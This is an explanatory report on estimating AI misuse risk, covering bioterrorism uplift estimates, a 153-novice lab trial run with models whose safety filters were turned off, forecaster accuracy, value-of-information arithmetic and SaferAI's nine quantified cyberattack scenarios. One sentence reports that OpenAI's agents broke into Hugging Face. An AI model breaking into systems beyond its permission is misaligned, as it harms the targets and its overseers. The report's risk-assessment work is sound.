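If every epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher, because 100,000 is the minimum death toll that counts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated both the probability and the harm of attacks by individuals or very small groups. If AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase is also 0.85 percentage points, but Righetti equates it with 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This death toll is higher than 850 only because Righetti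 assumes larger epidemics, with an implied average of about 1.4 million deaths each.

Eleven reviewers who filled in the same model reached broadly similar medians, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000, so the totals are more useful for showing that the stakes are large than for setting a budget.

The 0.4% estimate has two other weaknesses. It covers the whole package of safeguards, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for DNA screening or for better defences against jailbreaks. Some experts may also have included the effect of other precautions against epidemics, which would probably be more common in a world where the major economies require screening.

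### A trial with 153 novices

All these estimates depend on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how the trial worked:

1. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.
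2. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.
3. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks.
4. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

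The preregistered main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which used low-risk materials to represent the work of building a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped people finish, but it could not measure the effect precisely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

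Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Combining the data this way is reasonable, but the estimate deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen beforehand.

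Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it was less helpful than they had first believed, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Who predicted the result

Parry and colleagues asked their panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

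| | Internet only | With AI | AI multiplies success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, but their order stayed the same in more than 75% of Parry and colleagues' random resamples of the forecasts.

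The virologists expected far too many people to succeed, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI (last column), which was closest to the actual result. So the trial is good evidence that superforecasters can judge how difficult a task is for novices, but not that they were better at judging how much AI helps.

Three months after the first survey, 65 members of the panel learned the trial's results and estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people did not change their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

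These changes are small, given how wrong most of the panel had been about the trial, but they are reasonable if much of the risk has little to do with beginners using AI. For example, the question also covered laboratory accidents, and trained biologists could carry out an attack too. The original estimates varied far more than the median moved. A quarter of the panel had said 0.005% or less, and another quarter had said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after participants had seen the results and one another's forecasts.

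### Two errors in opposite directions

Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. They also expected it to be much more useful in a laboratory than it was. Correcting only the first mistake would raise the 0.3% estimate to 1.5%, while correcting only the second would lower it to 0.2%.

Planners need a separate correction for each step between an AI's test score and a harm, but for most steps nobody has the data to make one. Assuming faster progress everywhere because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI would have improved forecasts of the virology test but worsened forecasts of the trial.

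The gap between tests and practical work exists for researchers as well as beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

How long the gap will last depends on its cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the most serious mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Hands-on skill, which people can't easily learn from text, probably still matters, and if it is the main cause of the gap, better models might not help much. But this evidence makes it risky to treat the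 2025 result as a lasting limit on what AI can do for novices.

### When a trial is worth its cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), and setting it up took four people more than a year. A funder could have spent that money directly on safeguards, so the trial was the better use only if its result could change a decision.

Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected outcome of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the expected outcome of the best choice without it. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the value is zero.

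Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder with $20 million has to choose between two projects. A health programme will save 100 lives. Safeguards against AI-assisted attacks will save 300 lives if AI gives novices substantial practical help, but only 20 if it does not. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. Without a trial, the expected number of lives saved by the safeguards is:

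0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 20 = 104

This is slightly better than the health programme. With a trial that always gives the right answer, the funder can choose the better project in each case:

0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 160

Paying for the trial leaves $18.1 million, or 90.5% of the budget. If the number of lives saved is proportional to spending, the total falls to 145, which is still 41 more than without the trial.

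Real trials can produce wrong results. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The table applies both figures to the funder's problem, along with a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI gives no substantial help.

| Chance that the trial detects substantial help | Lives saved, after paying for the trial | Smallest budget that justifies the trial |
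|---|---|---|
| 100% | 145 | $5.4 million |
| 73% | 128 | $7.2 million |
| 36% | 108 | $15.3 million |
| No trial | 104 | |

With a 36% chance of detection, the trial is barely worth its cost, even though the funder is almost undecided between the two projects. A funder with only $5 million should skip even the perfect trial, because it would take 38% of the budget.

The starting probability also matters. If the funder is already 80% sure that AI gives substantial help, buying the safeguards without a trial saves an expected 244 lives. A perfect trial would raise that to 260 if it were free, but its cost would reduce the total to 235, so the funder should buy the safeguards straight away.

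The change from 0.3% to 0.2% after the Active Site trial was useful only to people whose decisions depended on it. A programme worth funding at any risk above 0.1% was worth funding both before and after the trial. But the trial also established how many novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. This makes the next trial easier to interpret. The panel said that if a repeat found 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the internet-only group, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They did not expect this soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

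Trial results also become less useful as models improve. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests to check each new model in between. This suits models that companies keep under their own control, because they can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows a problem. They can't do that once people have downloaded a model, so they need the evidence before they release it.

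METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building good ones can take months. Anthropic had already developed safeguards under its threshold for biological weapons by the time the trial began.

### What the trial could not test, and a later study

The trial may have underestimated how much AI could help a determined attacker. Participants had only eight weeks, with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. An attacker might spend much longer learning to use the models, or use software that makes the models more helpful.

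In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. So success would not have shown that someone working alone could make a dangerous virus.

The result also does not rule out that AI helps enough to matter. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths assumes, among other things, that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or just over 10 percentage points. An increase that large is less likely for making influenza, which is harder than the trial's tasks, but the trial was too small to exclude it. The trial also tested only novices, and METR expects studies of whether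 AI helps expert teams to be much harder to run.

In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* described a larger study of non-experts that compared a pre-release frontier model with internet access. More than 2,000 people registered, and the study had 527 usable teams. But it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it divided the participants in each field into three groups. That left an average of about 44 teams per group in each field, compared with about 76 people per group in the Active Site trial. Unless success was more common than in that trial, a doubling of the success rate within any one field would have been even harder to detect.

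## Nine quantified scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. It is the fullest attempt so far to attach probabilities to a list of AI threats. The Active Site trial measured how much AI helped beginners in a laboratory, but nobody can run a realistic trial in which government hackers attack a defence contractor with and without AI. So researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, combined written scenarios with expert estimates instead.

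### From a scenario to a yearly cost

The same formula applies to all nine scenarios:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs make 50 attempts each per year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The total is $20 million a year. AI then raises the four numbers to 25 gangs, 60 attempts, 5% and $600,000. Each number rises by only 20% or 25%, but the total more than doubles to $45 million.

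The researchers work in six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. They build a model of each scenario by splitting the attack into steps that must all succeed. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 groups, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers.
3. They set a baseline, which is the damage attackers would do without useful AI. It comes from incident reports, surveys and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews it.
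4. They pick benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) as indicators. After considering 24, they kept two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.
5. They ask experts how each number in the formula would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. They combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times.

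The scenario they document most fully is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten people breaks in through unpatched software, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. The baseline is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of ten gangs is based on little data. Murray and colleagues started from a rough estimate of 700 ransomware crews and assumed that about 200 were ten-person gangs. They assumed that 40% of these gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of those that did both broke in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of one to 40.

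They did check the ransom portion of the estimate. The baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms, or roughly $600 million when scaled up to all ransomware criminals, compared with a published total of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the cost of recovery, which comes mainly from one security company's survey.

### How errors compound

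If each of the four numbers is 50% too high, the total is about five times too high (1.5⁴). If each is twice what it should be, the total is 16 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each number were off by a factor of two in either direction, the total would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about four.

The table shows estimates from AI-simulated experts for the ransomware scenario when gangs have the best AI of October 2025. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

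| | Baseline | Range with AI | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 3.7 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 199 |

If all four numbers reached their extremes together, the highest total would be about 29,000 times the lowest. The simulated range is much narrower because a simulation rarely draws four extreme values at once. It may be too narrow, because the models leave out the link between how often attacks succeed and how many gangs attack. In their companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues note that more gangs would probably join in if attacks succeeded more often.

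The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. At the baseline, nine steps are uncertain, and the experts had to judge how AI would affect the five with less than an 85% chance of success. If AI raised each of those five probabilities by only a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 10.3%.

Many of these errors cancel when a team compares two defences against the same attack. Suppose dividing every target's network into separate sections would halve an intruder's chance of spreading, which would prevent half the baseline damage, or $51 million a year. Suppose also that better backups would cut recovery costs by 30%, which would prevent about $25 million. If there are 40 gangs instead of ten, both figures quadruple, but dividing the networks still prevents about twice as much damage.

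### Nine scenarios out of 560

Attackers, targets and attacks can combine in 560 ways. The researchers removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs breaking into well-guarded defence sites. They also removed near-duplicates and attacks for which AI would make little difference. Among the rest, they favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past.

The final list ranges from amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices to government spies who steal missile designs. The scenarios in between include data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, and traffic floods that knock websites offline. Ransomware and power network sabotage each appear twice, with a smaller and a larger target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. The ransomware results did not clearly show that it does.

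A preference for common attacks leaves out new ones. The researchers acknowledged this, giving the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm, but argued that such attacks would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios has an AI system as the attacker, so a team that used them as its whole threat list would not have been looking for that break-in. The researchers may still be right that new attacks account for a small share of financial losses, since ordinary cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

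The scenarios also measure all harm in dollars, although an attack on a power network can kill people. Because the experts estimated average damage, the totals probably give too little weight to rare, enormous attacks.

### What people and simulated experts estimated

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, and reasons for each. The experts answered once, discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and answered again. Even so, one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another gave an estimate that was a third of its baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

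The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a step that already works 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, while the number of gangs could grow tenfold. But the experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted, which AI doesn't change. One large operation, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Better tests of AI's hacking ability would not settle this disagreement, so a funder who wants narrower estimates might do better to pay for research on how criminals recruit.

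For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, having one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound, since halving three of the numbers in the formula cuts the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would add to the total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

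With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for invoice fraud. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall comes from the width of their ranges. For quantities, the study calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values, counting the most likely one four times. Suppose that the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $20 million. The average is:

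(1 + 4 × 2 + 20) / 6 ≈ $4.8 million

A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, with a range of only $1.5 million to $3.5 million:

(1.5 + 4 × 2.5 + 3.5) / 6 = $2.5 million

The expert thinks AI makes the attack worse, yet the average falls by almost half. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

The part of the formula that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. In each, AI mainly brought in more attackers, made attacks more likely to succeed, or raised the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

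Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risk to tackle first. Using them to compare two defences against the same attack is reasonable, but using them to compare two different attacks is riskier. The simulated experts gave lower quantities than people did, but similar probabilities. If they did the same in the other eight scenarios, their estimates made attacks where AI mainly adds attackers look less important relative to attacks where it mainly raises the chance of success.

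### The case against capability thresholds

The researchers want AI companies to go beyond capability thresholds. One objection is that a company that measures only what its models can do cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. Another is that companies apply thresholds to one ability at a time. Suppose one ability lets gangs make 40% more attempts, a second makes each attempt 40% more likely to succeed, and a third raises the damage from each success by 40%. A company that acts only when a single ability doubles the risk would do nothing, although the three together would multiply the total damage by 2.7.

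However, they do not want estimates to replace fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries use fixed requirements for failures they consider unacceptable and probability estimates for the wider range of risks. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with a limit set in advance. They leave the choice of limit to policymakers.

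The survey is better evidence that the two approaches can work together than of how much each contributes to safety. Fixed guarantees are harder to give for an AI model because nobody can take it apart like a reactor. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, regulators can still set fixed requirements for what surrounds a model, such as its protection against theft.

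### Weak tests, adapting attackers and shared errors

SaferAI's models also depend on benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to some of the attacks. Invoice fraud showed the largest increase, yet it depends on persuasion, which neither benchmark tests. The researchers linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files, though they acknowledge that the fit is poor.

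Turning a score into a level of ability also loses information. The researchers ranked BountyBench's 47 problems by difficulty, and the best AI they knew of had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would make 120, so the researchers treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest problems and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The simulated experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI with different abilities from the real one.

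Touzet and colleagues point out that a phishing gang learns from its first 100 failures, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the risk. For instance, a gang whose success rate rises from 1% to 3% after 100 attempts can expect four successes in 200 attempts, rather than the two expected at a constant 1%. Defenders learn too, but the nine models hold defences constant because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Ransom payments also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In one survey they cite, the average payment halved between 2024 and 2025, which would keep total payments flat even if the number of successful attacks doubled.

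Another weakness is that one AI model plays all five simulated experts, so they probably share many of the same errors, and averaging reduces only the errors that differ between them. The researchers found that the model gave nearly the same answer whichever of the two benchmarks they based the question on, but it could still be consistently wrong. A human expert also checked all the simulated estimates for implausible ones, which should catch wild answers but not a general tendency to guess low.

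A little more evidence supports the human review of the baselines. In one test, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities a reviewer was checking, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that at least some experts do more than approve what they are shown.

### Later evidence and possible tests

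AI improved on Cybench faster in 2025 than forecasters had expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, scored about 20%. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the problems its developer gave it. Underestimating the speed of progress does less harm to SaferAI's method than to a forecast tied to a date, because the method gives an estimate for each level of ability, whenever AI reaches it. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely total rises from $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 to $196 million with an AI that has mastered both benchmarks. After that, the scores can't rise, so the researchers would need harder tests and new estimates.

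Evidence about real attacks would test the models more directly. If AI-assisted attacks rose sharply, and were faster and more persistent than before but of familiar kinds, that would support the researchers' preference for attacks that had been common in the past.

But it would also suggest more attempts per attacker, which in their models was never the largest cause of the increase. In that case, the simulated experts might have underestimated the number of attempts, just as they often gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did.

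The models also leave out the speed of adoption. They assume that every attacker makes full use of the available AI, and on that assumption the AI of October 2025 was already enough to increase the damage in most of the scenarios. But criminals may take months to adopt new tools, so a model meant to guide next year's spending would also need an estimate of how quickly attackers adopt AI.

The method paper predicts that once AI masters BountyBench, each ransomware gang should carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt files, enough for companies that monitor cybercrime to notice. This prediction would be a stricter test. A count of such attacks could show that the estimate was wrong, although a police operation against one large ransomware group could hide a real increase.
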